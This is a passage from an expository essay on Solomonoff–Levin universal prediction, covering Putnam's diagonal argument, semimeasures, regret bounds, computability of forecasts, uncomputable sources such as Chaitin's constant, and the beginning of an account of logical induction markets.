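The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour replied in 1994 that the comparison with Carnap is unfair. No program can generate a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis. If the stream counts as part of the method, the method fails the computability condition, and if it counts as outside help, Carnap's methods are entitled to the same help.

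Sterkenburg goes further by distinguishing a particular method from a recipe for building methods. For every computable pattern, some computable version of the hypothetico-deductive method has that pattern in its stream and learns it. The same is true of mixtures, because one can build a computable mixture over a list that contains the pattern. Both recipes are universal in this sense, but neither has a computable version that learns every pattern. This seems to refute Putnam's claim that the defect is peculiar to Carnap's approach, although it does not affect the impossibility proof.

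It is also unclear whether human inventiveness overcomes this limit. If a program could reproduce how people come up with hypotheses in response to data, then people and method together would form a computable predictor, with a diagonal sequence of its own. Putnam's assumption that scientists would eventually notice every computable pattern would then be false. The assumption can hold only if the way people invent hypotheses is uncomputable, and nobody knows whether it is.

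One can also extend a computable mixture mechanically by finding the rival that defeats it and adding that rival to the pool, as with the newcomer D. The new mixture keeps up with the old rival, but a new rival defeats it. A program could repeat this step after every round, but the whole procedure would then be a single computable method, so the diagonal argument would apply to it too.

### Matching a limited pool

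Putnam's argument matters little to someone who only wants to match a limited pool. The forecasters from earlier are one such pool: A (0.9 for a 1 every time), B (0.5 every time) and C (0.9 for the pattern 1010...), with starting weights of 1/3. Their mixture is computable, so it has a diagonal sequence, which begins 0100010. The mixture loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols, but only because every member also does badly on them. Its regret against each member is at most 1.58 bits, so each member must lose at least 998.4 bits on the same symbols. B loses exactly 1,000.

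This holds for any pool of methods that a program can list. No method in the pool does appreciably better than guessing on the diagonal sequence against the mixture, and the method that predicts this sequence is always outside the pool. The argument is a problem only for a reasoner who wants to match that method too.

A limited pool can still be very large, such as all programs that produce their forecast for round t within t² steps. Unlike the programs that always finish, these can be listed by a program, which goes through all programs, stops any that exceeds the limit, and substitutes a forecast of 0.5. The mixture over this pool is computable and has constant regret against every member. However, the rival that defeats the mixture runs it once a round and adds only a few steps. If the mixture kept comfortably within the limit, the rival would too, and would belong to the pool. The mixture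 must therefore be slower than the programs it covers.

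## The Solomonoff–Levin mixture over all programs

Putnam's argument rules out a computable mixture over all computable predictors. No program can list these predictors, because no program can tell in general which programs always finish. Solomonoff and Levin avoided this problem by including every program of a certain form, even those that at some point stop printing symbols forever. A program can list this larger pool. The mixture over it both stays within a constant of every member and belongs to the pool itself, which is impossible when the pool is the set of all computable predictors.

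### Machines fed with coin tosses

A *monotone machine* is a Turing machine that reads its input and prints its output from left to right. It can compute for any length of time between symbols, but it cannot erase what it has printed. If the input is a series of fair coin tosses, the output is random too. The probability that the output begins with the string x is written ν(x), and a predictor can use these values as its probabilities for whole sequences.

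Here is a toy example. The machine reads two bits and then does one of four things:

- After 00, it prints 1s for ever.
- After 01, it prints 1010... for ever.
- After 10, it prints 11 and then falls silent.
- After 11, it copies the rest of its input to its output.

The output begins with 11 if the input begins with 00, 10 or 1111, so the probability of 11 is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 18/32. The output begins with 111 if the input begins with 00 or 11111, which has probability 9/32. It begins with 110 only if the input begins with 11110, which has probability 1/32. Together, 111 and 110 have probability 10/32, which is 8/32 less than the probability of 11. The difference is the probability that the input begins with 10, in which case the output stops after 11.

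A *semimeasure* is an assignment of probabilities that may lose some in this way. It gives the empty sequence at most 1, and for every x it satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

An ordinary probability measure has equality throughout. A semimeasure's forecasts are ratios, as before. After 11, the toy machine gives probability 1/2 to a 1 and 1/18 to a 0, and the remaining 4/9 goes to neither symbol. This increases the machine's log loss. If a 1 comes next, the loss is 1 bit, whereas the same forecasts rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1 would lose only 0.15 bits.

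The meaning of the lost probability is open to interpretation. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, mentions that one can treat it as the probability that the sequence is finite, or as evidence that supports neither symbol. Sterkenburg is sceptical of a similar proposal, that it represents the chance of the universe ending. He argues that if the prediction game is as general as its supporters claim, the sequence itself should be able to encode that possibility. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a pool with a universal member.

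The advantage of this pool is that its machines can be listed. A machine's construction determines whether it reads and prints in one direction only, so one can write out all the machines built that way without finding out which of them stop printing.

### Approaching a probability from below

A program can approximate ν(x) for any monotone machine. At stage s, it runs the machine for s steps on every input of up to s bits and adds up the probabilities of the inputs that have produced x so far. This total never decreases as s grows, and it converges to ν(x). A function that some program can approximate from below in this way is called *semi-computable*.

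The program gives no indication of how close its estimate is to the true probability. For example, the earlier program that searches for twin primes could print a 1 for each pair it finds. It would then contribute to the probability of every run of 1s if there are infinitely many pairs, but only to runs up to some length if there are finitely many. After a long wait with no new 1, an observer can't tell whether another will come.

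Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, proved the converse, that every semi-computable semimeasure describes the output of some monotone machine fed with coin tosses. Their construction treats the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. If the current lower bound on ν(1) is 0.3, the machine reserves parts of this interval with total length 0.3 for the output 1, and prints a 1 once the tosses so far guarantee that the number lies there. If the bound later rises to 0.35, it reserves another 0.05. It reserves separate parts for 10 and 11 inside the region for 1, and so on for longer sequences. If the number falls in a part that the machine never reserves, the machine prints nothing, which accounts for the missing probability.

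Any semi-computable ν that dominates all computable predictors must lose some probability. Suppose it lost none. Then ν(0) and ν(1) would add up to exactly 1, and a program could raise lower bounds on both until the bounds added up to 0.999. Each bound would then be within 0.001 of the true value. The same method works for longer sequences, so ν would be computable. But Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor dominates all computable predictors.

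### The universal semimeasure M

Number the monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each one a codeword in such a way that no codeword is the beginning of another. A universal machine U reads a codeword and then treats the rest of its input exactly as the corresponding machine would. Now feed U with coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p).

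The sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more symbols, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program of n bits contributes 2^−n, the probability that n coin tosses produce it. The sum leaves out any program whose beginning already produces x, since otherwise the same tosses would count twice.

The proof that M dominates every semi-computable semimeasure ν is short.

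1. Some machine Tᵢ produces ν from coin tosses, by the converse above.
2. If the codeword for Tᵢ has c bits, the tosses begin with it with probability 2^−c.
3. The tosses after the codeword are still fair, and U does with them what Tᵢ would do. In this case its output begins with x with probability ν(x).
4. Other inputs may also produce x, but they can only add to the total. So M(x) ≥ 2^−c ν(x) for every x, and M's regret against ν never exceeds c bits.

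U is a monotone machine, so M is a semi-computable semimeasure and belongs to the pool that it dominates, which makes it a *universal member* of that pool. Zvonkin and Levin state this theorem and add that the computable measures have no universal member, which they give as one reason for introducing the semi-computable ones.

The diagonal sequence against M, on which M loses at least 1 bit per round, still exists. But to print it, a program would have to compute which side of 1/2 each forecast lies on. If a program could do that, M would give the sequence positive weight and lose at most a fixed number of bits on it in total. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that M is not computable.

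M is closely related to the mixtures of the earlier sections, which averaged over predictors with forecasts of their own. In M, each complete input produces one fixed output, and all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the input, but a single program can still contribute a full set of forecasts. The program that copies its input, for instance, contributes those of a fair coin. Hutter notes that M agrees, up to a constant factor, with the weighted average of all semi-computable semimeasures in which each semimeasure ν has weight 2^−K(ν). Sterkenburg reports the sharper result that the two definitions produce exactly the same class of semimeasures if the universal machine and the weights are allowed to vary. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), however, some semi-computable semimeasures are universal, in that they dominate all the others, but are not equivalent to any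 mixture in this class.

### A penalty of 500 bits

The constant c is the length of a description of the rival method ν, and the shortest description that U accepts has length K(ν). So on any sequence, M's total loss exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits plus a constant that depends only on U. A method with a 500-bit description can therefore beat M by at most about 500 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

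Rivals can beat M on some sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives the example of a sequence of all 0s, on which a machine that prints only 0s loses nothing while M always loses something. The bound limits how much more than a rival M can lose in total. If the 500-bit method predicts a sequence with certainty and is always right, M can give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less in at most about 500 rounds, because each such round adds at least 1 bit to M's loss. The bound does not restrict when these rounds occur, and some may come very late.

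An allowance of 500 bits is large for short sequences. The indifferent rule, which always gives 1/2, loses exactly 500 bits on 500 symbols, so over that length the bound guarantees no better performance against this rival than the indifferent rule achieves. After 1,000 symbols, M may still be behind by half a bit per symbol, and the allowance falls to 0.0005 bits per symbol only after a million.

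A 500-bit program is very short, about 62 characters of text. A weather forecaster might predict each day whether it will rain using a program of ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. The bound is then no better than guessing for the first 80,000 days, or 219 years. M may do much better than its bound. It also contains many simple methods, such as Laplace's rule, at a small penalty, so it can't fall far behind them. Hutter accepts that M's predictions on short sequences can be arbitrary, since they depend on the choice of U. He recommends giving M our existing scientific knowledge as additional input. The relevant penalty is then the length of the method's description given that knowledge. If the input included a good meteorology textbook, the forecaster's program might need far fewer than 80,000 further bits.

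No other construction would remove the penalty. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 500 symbols, and for each one there is a method that is certain of that sequence followed by 0s forever. Describing each method takes only slightly more than 500 bits, because the description just has to contain the sequence. Any predictor's probabilities for these sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less. The predictor loses at least 500 bits on that sequence, while the method that is certain of it loses none. So no predictor can have a much better guarantee than M's against all methods of this length. Hutter also shows that no other semi-computable choice of weights improves on 2^−K(ν) by more than a constant.

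When the data are partly random, the bound gives a convergence theorem. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities, over infinitely many rounds, is at most about K(μ) ln 2. If μ has a 500-bit description, this limit is about 347, so the expected number of rounds in which M's probability for some symbol is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000. M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

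On an unbroken record, such as that of the sunrises, M's total loss never exceeds the length of a short program that prints 1s. Even so, M never becomes certain, because after n 1s, programs that print exactly n 1s and then a 0 still fit the data. Such a program must specify n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most n. Zvonkin and Levin conclude that M assigns a break in the record a probability of roughly 1/n, or more if n has a short description, as a million does. They warn against taking 1/n as the actual probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, since that would be right only for someone who knew nothing about the sun except its record.

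### The forecasts are harder to approach than M

M is semi-computable only in the probabilities it assigns to whole sequences. A predictor needs forecasts, and M's forecast of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but as these estimates increase, their ratio may rise or fall.

Suppose that the programs found so far give M(x) a lower bound of 3/8 and M(x1) a lower bound of 3/16, so the estimated forecast is 1/2. Then another program, 3 bits long, prints x. The bound on M(x) rises by 1/8 to 1/2, and the forecast drops to 3/8. A million steps later, the same program prints a 1, which raises the bound on M(x1) to 5/16 and the forecast to 5/8.

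This shows only that the obvious way of approximating the forecasts doesn't approach them from below, but Leike and Hutter proved that no other way does either. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that reuses Putnam's original construction with the two symbols exchanged. If some program did approach all of M's forecasts from below, another program could print enough 1s for M's forecast of another 1 to exceed 0.5, then print a single 0, and repeat this forever.

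A long enough run of 1s always exists. A sequence that is all 1s from some point on is computable, so M's total loss on it is finite and its forecasts for another 1 tend to 1. The program could find such a run by computing lower bounds on the forecasts for all lengths in parallel until one exceeds 0.5. A lower bound never has to be lowered, so the true forecast at that length is also above 0.5.

The resulting sequence consists of blocks of 1s separated by single 0s. M gives each 0 a probability below 0.5, because its two forecasts add up to at most 1, so it loses more than 1 bit on each one. There are infinitely many 0s, so its total loss has no limit. But a program prints this sequence. If the shortest such program has 500 bits, M's total loss on the sequence can't exceed 500 bits, yet it passes 500 bits by the 500th 0. The supposed program therefore does not exist.

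Suitable moments for inserting a 0 still exist, because after any finite beginning, M eventually assigns a high probability to another 1 if enough 1s follow. But no program can confirm, again and again, that such a moment has arrived.

Leike and Hutter's own proof uses sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before. It compares M with a rival predictor that copies M's forecasts for the first symbol of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second repeating it. If M's forecasts were semi-computable, this rival would be in the pool and M would dominate it. But an earlier theorem gives such a sequence on which M keeps assigning probability less than 1 to the repeated symbols, so that the rival's probability for the sequence exceeds M's by an unbounded factor.

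M's forecasts are only *limit-computable*. A suitable program's guesses eventually settle on the right value, but they may rise and fall on the way, and we can't tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that gives a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. They think an ideal must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it and it would be useless in practice.

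One way to get rid of the lost probability is to rescale M's forecasts after each symbol so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did. Rescaling can only raise the probabilities, so the new predictor still dominates the pool, but by the argument about 0.999 it can't be semi-computable. Another way is to remove every program that ever falls silent. This is worse, because one would have to know, for example, whether there are infinitely many twin primes before deciding whether to keep the program that prints a 1 for each pair.

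| | Probabilities of whole sequences | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M | Semi-computable | Limit-computable |
| M, rescaled | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Not limit-computable (for some universal machines) | Not limit-computable (for some universal machines) |

Enlarging the pool again, to all limit-computable predictors, would bring M's forecasts inside it, but the new pool would have no universal member. For any limit-computable predictor, one could calculate its forecasts with an *oracle*, a device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts, and so construct Putnam's diagonal sequence against it. Whatever one can calculate with this oracle, a program can approach with guesses that settle. So the diagonal sequence is limit-computable, and the predictor that is certain of it belongs to the pool. Sterkenburg points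 out that stronger oracles only move the problem to larger pools.

In practice, anyone predicting with M would have to stop the approximation in each round and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, that program and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's diagonal sequence defeats it. If no program decides, the procedure depends on something no machine can do, and Sterkenburg sees little left of the idea that M is attainable.

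### From Solomonoff to Levin

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he was already interested in inductive inference and exchanged views with Carnap, who taught there. His theory began close to Carnap's programme, which Putnam later attacked.

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of prediction. One weights each sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it, which is the idea behind M. Another is the mixture over all computable measures. Solomonoff thought the first of the four was probably equivalent to the other three, but he warned in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

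Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the theory exact. He published the universal semimeasure in the 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin. His dissertation of January 1971, on the same ideas, appeared in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an undated account of his research, Levin explains that Solomonoff's measures, which lose no probability, did not fit algorithms that may run forever without a result. Levin replaced them with semimeasures and found that these have a universal member. He nevertheless calls Solomonoff's approach "very important conceptually".

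Zvonkin and Levin described the main difficulty in 1970, before Solomonoff published his proof of convergence in 1978. They wrote that M corresponds to what people intuitively mean by "a priori probability", the probability to assign when one knows nothing in advance, but that using it as a foundation for statistics is difficult because M is not computable.

### Does M solve the problem of induction?

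Several of the theory's leading proponents think it solves the problem of induction, or nearly does. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, say in its 2019 edition that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem, as quoted by Sterkenburg. Rathmanner and Hutter say one can now argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference "is solved". Leike and Hutter say the theory "arguably solves the induction problem", because M converges to the truth whenever the data come from a computable measure.

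Hutter argues that, besides converging, M solves problems that trouble other theories of confirmation. If one starts with Laplace's even spread of weight over all biases, the hypothesis that every raven is black keeps probability 0 no matter how many black ravens are observed. Under M, the probability that all further ravens will be black tends to 1. Another problem, that of old evidence, is what weight someone who already knows the evidence should give to a new theory. Astronomers, for example, knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. In Levin's pool, the theory has had a weight all along, which depends only on the length of its description. Adjusting a theory to fit known facts makes its description longer and so reduces its weight.

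Sterkenburg comes to the opposite conclusion. Putnam wanted a method that matches every possible method and is itself a possible method. M meets these conditions only if the possible methods are exactly the predictors derivable from semi-computable semimeasures, which Sterkenburg finds hardly a natural description of them. He also objects to dropping the requirement that M be a possible method and valuing it for its convergence alone, because the plain mixture over all computable measures would then serve as well. That mixture loses no probability, and assuming that the data come from a computable measure is simpler than assuming that they come from a semi-computable semimeasure.

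Hutter's answer to this last point is that no program can even list the members of the plain mixture, whereas a program can at least approach M's forecasts. M might then be seen as the best available compromise between Putnam's conditions, but Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts. He adds that if the conditions were requirements to begin with, the right conclusion is that "there can be no universal prediction method".

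Sterkenburg seems to be right on the question that Putnam raised. M belongs to its own pool because of a property of its probabilities for whole sequences. Its forecasts are ratios of those probabilities and lack this property. Membership would have to hold for the forecasts, since people use them to predict. The convergence theorem also doesn't answer Hume, because it assumes that a computable process generates the data, and Hume asked what justifies assumptions of that kind. The regret bound needs no such assumption, but it holds for a method that no program can carry out.

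## Uncomputable worlds: programs as ways of reasoning

One can read the list of programs in two ways. On the *world reading*, each program is a way the world might be, and its weight is the probability that the world is that way. This reading requires an assumption about nature. The *method reading* requires no such assumption. It treats each program as a way of forecasting, and the program's weight only determines the maximum number of bits by which the mixture's loss can exceed the program's.

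The mathematics is the same on both readings. For example, if an urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same mark, the chances for the next draw are exactly those of Laplace's rule. On the world reading, the program for Laplace's rule is the hypothesis that such an urn produces the data, while on the method reading it is a way of forecasting from frequencies that anyone can follow without believing that hypothesis.

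### What each reading assumes

Hutter mostly treats the members of the pool as worlds, which he calls "environments". He argues that the computable ones are enough in practice because they include all of today's valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an inductive assumption, and a hard one to evaluate, because it implies that every sequence we encounter comes from a computable process.

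Schervish's remark that nature need not share the statistician's limits expresses the same doubt. He was commenting on Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), which argued that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a certain test must agree in the long run, and that the agreed values can count as objectively correct. Sterkenburg instead uses the remark to justify restricting the rivals to programs, whatever nature is like.

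The two readings differ on uncomputable sequences. Every predictor in the pool has infinite total loss on such a sequence. If a predictor's total loss were finite, the probability it gives to the sequence so far would level off at some value L above zero. Beyond some point, the branches that leave the sequence would have a combined probability below L/2. A program could then print the sequence by searching, at each length, for the only continuation with a probability above about 3L/4, so the sequence would be computable. The search needs only lower bounds on the probabilities, so the argument also applies to M.

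If the programs are read as possible worlds, this means that M rules out every particular uncomputable history before any data arrive, which looks dogmatic because nobody is certain that nature is computable. If they are read as methods of reasoning, it is a limit that M shares with every rival method.

### Reichenbach's defence again

Sterkenburg compares the reading of programs as methods of reasoning with Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach claimed only that induction succeeds wherever some method can. Nobody can rule out uncomputable sequences on which the mixture fails, but one can hope to prove that the mixture succeeds whenever some program does.

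The comparison depends on what counts as success, since the guarantee covers total loss and not the convergence of forecasts. Sterkenburg notes that even two versions of M built from different universal machines can fail to converge to the same forecasts on some sequences, although each dominates the other. The guarantee is weaker than Reichenbach's goal in that a bounded difference in total loss allows occasional bad forecasts, but it is more informative in that it also covers sequences on which every method has only partial success.

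### A signal that no program can produce

Suppose astronomers find an object that emits the binary digits of *Chaitin's constant*, Ω. This number is the probability that a certain universal machine halts when coin tosses determine its input. The machine must be one on which no halting program is the beginning of another. Any program that prints the first n digits of Ω is at least about n bits long, so no program prints them all.

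Alice forecasts with M. Bob is a human who correctly believes that the object emits Ω. His belief hardly helps him predict the digits. With great effort he might work out the first seven, which would put him 7 bits ahead of someone who guesses, but he has no way to continue and soon must guess too. After 10,000 digits, Bob and Alice have each lost nearly 10,000 bits. Alice's loss can exceed the guesser's by at most a constant, and because Ω has no short descriptions, it can't fall below the guesser's by more than a constant either.

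Bob can still use the digits to predict something else. The first n digits of Ω are enough to settle whether any program of up to n bits halts:

1. Run all programs in parallel, and add 2^−ℓ to a total whenever a program of ℓ bits halts.
2. Wait until the total exceeds the number formed by the first n digits. The total now differs from Ω by less than 2^−n.
3. Any program of up to n bits that has not halted by now never will, because it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω.

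Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. If that program has 500 bits, Bob can use 500 digits from the object to work out whether a counterexample exists, given enough time. He can then predict whether mathematicians will ever report one, and do the same for many other conjectures.

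Bob's whole method is a program applied to the data. The program doesn't need to contain Ω, because the object supplies the digits. The program belongs to the pool, so on the whole record of digits and mathematical news, Alice's total loss exceeds Bob's by at most roughly the length of his method. If the object were emitting false digits, step 2 might never finish, and the program would then produce no more output. Levin's pool includes programs that can stall in this way.

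Sometimes Alice does far better than Bob could. An uncomputable sequence need not look random. Suppose another object goes through a list of programs and emits a 1 for each one that halts and a 0 for each one that doesn't. Someone who knew how many of the first million programs halt could run them all until that many had halted, and would then know that the rest never will. Stating the number takes 20 bits, and stating where to stop takes perhaps another 30. So a program of about 50 bits plus a constant prints all million answers, and M's total loss on them is no greater than that. Nobody knows the number, and no program can calculate such numbers in general, but M's sum includes the right program along with all the wrong ones.

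### Two objects with the same digits

Now suppose that two objects emit the same digits, one just after the other, so the combined sequence consists of pairs such as 00 11 00. Bob soon notices that every second digit copies the one before. He gives each new digit a probability of 1/2 and its copy a probability of 1, so he loses 1 bit per pair.

The regret bound covers only Alice's total loss, so it doesn't prove that she learns the pattern, even though Bob's method is a short program. She could keep losing bits on the copies and make up for it by predicting the new digits better than Bob does. Solomonoff's convergence theorem would answer whether she does if the new digits came from coin tosses, but it doesn't apply to a source that no computable process describes.

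Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) report in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that experts failed to answer this question for six years after Hutter posed it in 2004. They proved that Alice does learn the pattern if she rescales M's forecasts to add up to 1. Her probability for the copied digit then tends to 1, whatever the new digits are. The same holds for any symbols that a computable rule determines from the earlier ones, as long as the rule always finishes and is never wrong on the sequence.

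Their proof is about the programs that fit the sequence so far but would print a wrong copy next. If each such program's output is cut off at its first wrong copy, the program in effect also describes where its output ends. Descriptions that include an end point take more bits, and their share of the total weight shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

Without the rescaling, M can fail to learn the copies, and Leike and Hutter's proof about M's forecasts relied on this failure. Lattimore and colleagues attribute it to programs that stop producing output but still take up a share of the probability. Most other results about M hold with or without rescaling.

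The claim that the share shrinks relies on a theorem that four other mathematicians communicated privately and apparently never published. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) define M's error on a fixed symbol as the probability that its rescaled forecast gives to the wrong value. They prove that the sum of the squared errors is finite, so the errors tend to zero. This confirms the 2011 result without the unpublished theorem.

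However, their limit on this sum is enormous. For a pattern with a k-bit program, it grows like k⁴4ᵏ, and for k = 100 the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁰. They don't know whether a much smaller limit holds in general. They also show that the sum of the unsquared errors has no fixed limit. Even for the pattern in which every second symbol is 0, there are arbitrarily long sequences on which the errors add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)², where N is the length. This extremely slow growth doesn't contradict the regret bound, because M makes up for these errors on the other symbols.

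The trouble arises because M has to predict the new digits as well as the copies. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider a version of M whose programs receive the new digits as input and predict only the copies. The proof of the regret bound then applies to the copies alone, and the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus a constant for k = 100. This version seems a better model of Bob, since he doesn't try to predict the new digits either.

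More ordinary problems can have the same structure, such as Lattimore and colleagues' example of learning to read characters from labelled images. The rule for labelling an image may be simple even if the process that generates the images is complex or uncomputable.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

An uncomputable source may also involve chance. An example is a coin that gives a 1 with probability Ω. No program can calculate Ω to unlimited accuracy, so the coin itself is not in the pool, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

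Hutter shows that M still predicts the coin well. Laplace's rule is a mixture over coins of every bias, almost all of them uncomputable, but its forecasts are simple fractions, so it is computable and belongs to M's pool. The same is true of every other computable mixture predictor, whatever sources it covers. M's usual regret bound against each of these predictors holds on every sequence, so it also holds on average over any source, computable or not. If Laplace's rule has a 200-bit description, after a million tosses M's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the coin's exact bias by at most about 210 bits plus a constant. About 10 of those bits are the expected regret of Laplace's rule.

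Hutter thinks uncomputable sources can safely be ignored, but he offers this result to readers who remain uneasy about them. For coins, it gives those readers good reason not to worry. The proof requires the rival to be computable but assumes nothing about the source, so Hutter's argument here belongs to the method reading, even though he starts from worlds. The argument also shows that this reading guarantees little when no computable rival does well. For example, the best computable mixtures can only guess the digits of Ω, and M may do no better.

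### Objections to the method reading

The method reading works only if human reasoning is mechanical, and it may not be. Brains are physical objects, so if nature contains uncomputable processes, brains might use them. None of our evidence about minds is wholly independent of our evidence about the physical world. The method reading therefore depends slightly more on assumptions about nature than it first appears to.

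Some finite program does reproduce everything a given person will ever predict, because people have finite memories and finite lives. But this gives almost no protection against predicting much worse than that person. If the only program for a person's next 1,000 forecasts is a list of them at 10 bits each, the penalty is about 10,000 bits, while someone who assigns 50% to every answer on 1,000 yes-or-no questions loses only 1,000 bits.

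A better reply treats the person's intuitions as data. Suppose Carol can inexplicably announce each digit of Ω just before the object emits it. "Expect whatever Carol announces" is a very short program, so if M receives her announcements as input, its errors on the digits add up to a small constant, however she produces the announcements. Schurz's meta-inductivist would follow Paul the octopus in the same way. This reply works only if M receives each announcement before it has to predict the digit. If Carol reveals her forecasts only afterwards, the guarantee does not apply, and she can beat M by any margin.

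The set of all programs is much larger than the set of methods people use, so M also does about as well as good methods that nobody has thought of yet. This partly answers the objection that, even if all human methods are programs, matching them may be of little use because people may reason badly. The objection still holds in the hardest worlds, where every program fails and M fails too.

Another complaint is that reasoning involves more than predicting observations. Bob wants to know what the object is and why it emits Ω. A program that uses the digits to settle mathematical questions could count as treating the object as a source of Ω, but someone has to add that interpretation. When programs are read as methods rather than worlds, their weights are no longer degrees of belief about what the world is like, and a high weight shows only that a method has forecast well. The complaint seems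 correct, and it counts against any claim that M is a complete account of reasoning, though not against the regret bound.

Finally, Bob can state in one sentence that the object emits Ω, but no program prints Ω, so the pool contains no such world. The world reading therefore gives no weight to a hypothesis that a person can define, partly test and reasonably take seriously, which is a serious problem. Suppose Bob gives the hypothesis a probability of 1% and it is true. If he could work out all its consequences, he would lose at most about 6.6 bits, however many digits there were, while Alice would fall behind him without limit.

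But Bob can calculate only a few early digits. He can use later ones to check conjectures, and he can write down the sentence that expresses his belief, but a program can do all of this too. His hypothesis can improve his forecasts only through steps he can carry out, so it would give him a lasting advantage over Alice only if he could compute more than any program can. A guarantee against reasoners of that kind would need a larger pool.

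## Logical induction: every fast trader in one market

M's regret bound doesn't account for computing time. A program in M's pool can run for a million years before each forecast. A reasoner with limited time can be uncertain even when it has all the relevant information. For instance, finding out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 requires no observation, but the calculation takes time.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their method resembles a mixture over all programs, except that the programs bet against the method and have to be fast.

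### The problem with ordinary probability

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit of π is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply this. So anyone who is certain of the axioms and obeys the laws of probability must already be certain of the digit, and of everything else the axioms imply, even if they haven't worked it out.

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to give statements probabilities that become accurate well before the proofs arrive. Giving every statement a probability of 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof turns up eventually gives the right answer for every theorem, but it is useless as a guide to open questions.

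### Prices, proofs and traders

Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price is 70 cents on day n, the reasoner gives the statement a 70% probability that day and will buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A *market* is a program that calculates the prices for every day.

Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that produces a growing list of established statements. On day n, the standard example lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

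A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that takes all the prices so far, including today's, and returns the number of shares of each statement to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices can't cause a jump in the orders. The program must run in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps it takes on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ + 100. A trader can calculate for longer each day, but it can't keep doubling its time every day.

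Some statements are never proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to all statements that agrees with the statements established so far and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit.

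Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents each day until the deductive process proves the statement. From then on it risks nothing and gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process establishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

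The *logical induction criterion* says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

### Building the market

The construction starts with a list of all polynomial-time traders. As with the predictors limited to t² steps, a time limit makes the list possible. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial that sets its daily time limit, and a program that exceeds the limit places no orders that day. The list includes all such pairs, so every polynomial-time trader appears on it.

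Next, the construction gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any orders that could take its losses beyond b in some plausible world. A trader that would never have lost that much trades exactly as before. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the construction includes a copy of each trader for every whole number b.

A trader called the *trading firm* then combines all these copies. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and adds them up. The kth trader joins on day k, so the firm has only finitely many traders to run on any day. There are infinitely many budgets, but beyond a certain size the budget makes no difference, so the firm can add up the remaining copies in one step. The copy of trader k with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars. These amounts add up to $2 over all k and b, so the firm can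 never lose more than that.

Finally, the program has to find prices at which the firm can't profit. For a single statement this is easy. If the firm would buy at 30 cents and sell at 40 cents, its trades change continuously with the price, so at some price in between it does neither. If it would buy at every price, the program sets the price at $1, where a buyer can't gain, and if it would sell at every price, the program sets the price at zero.

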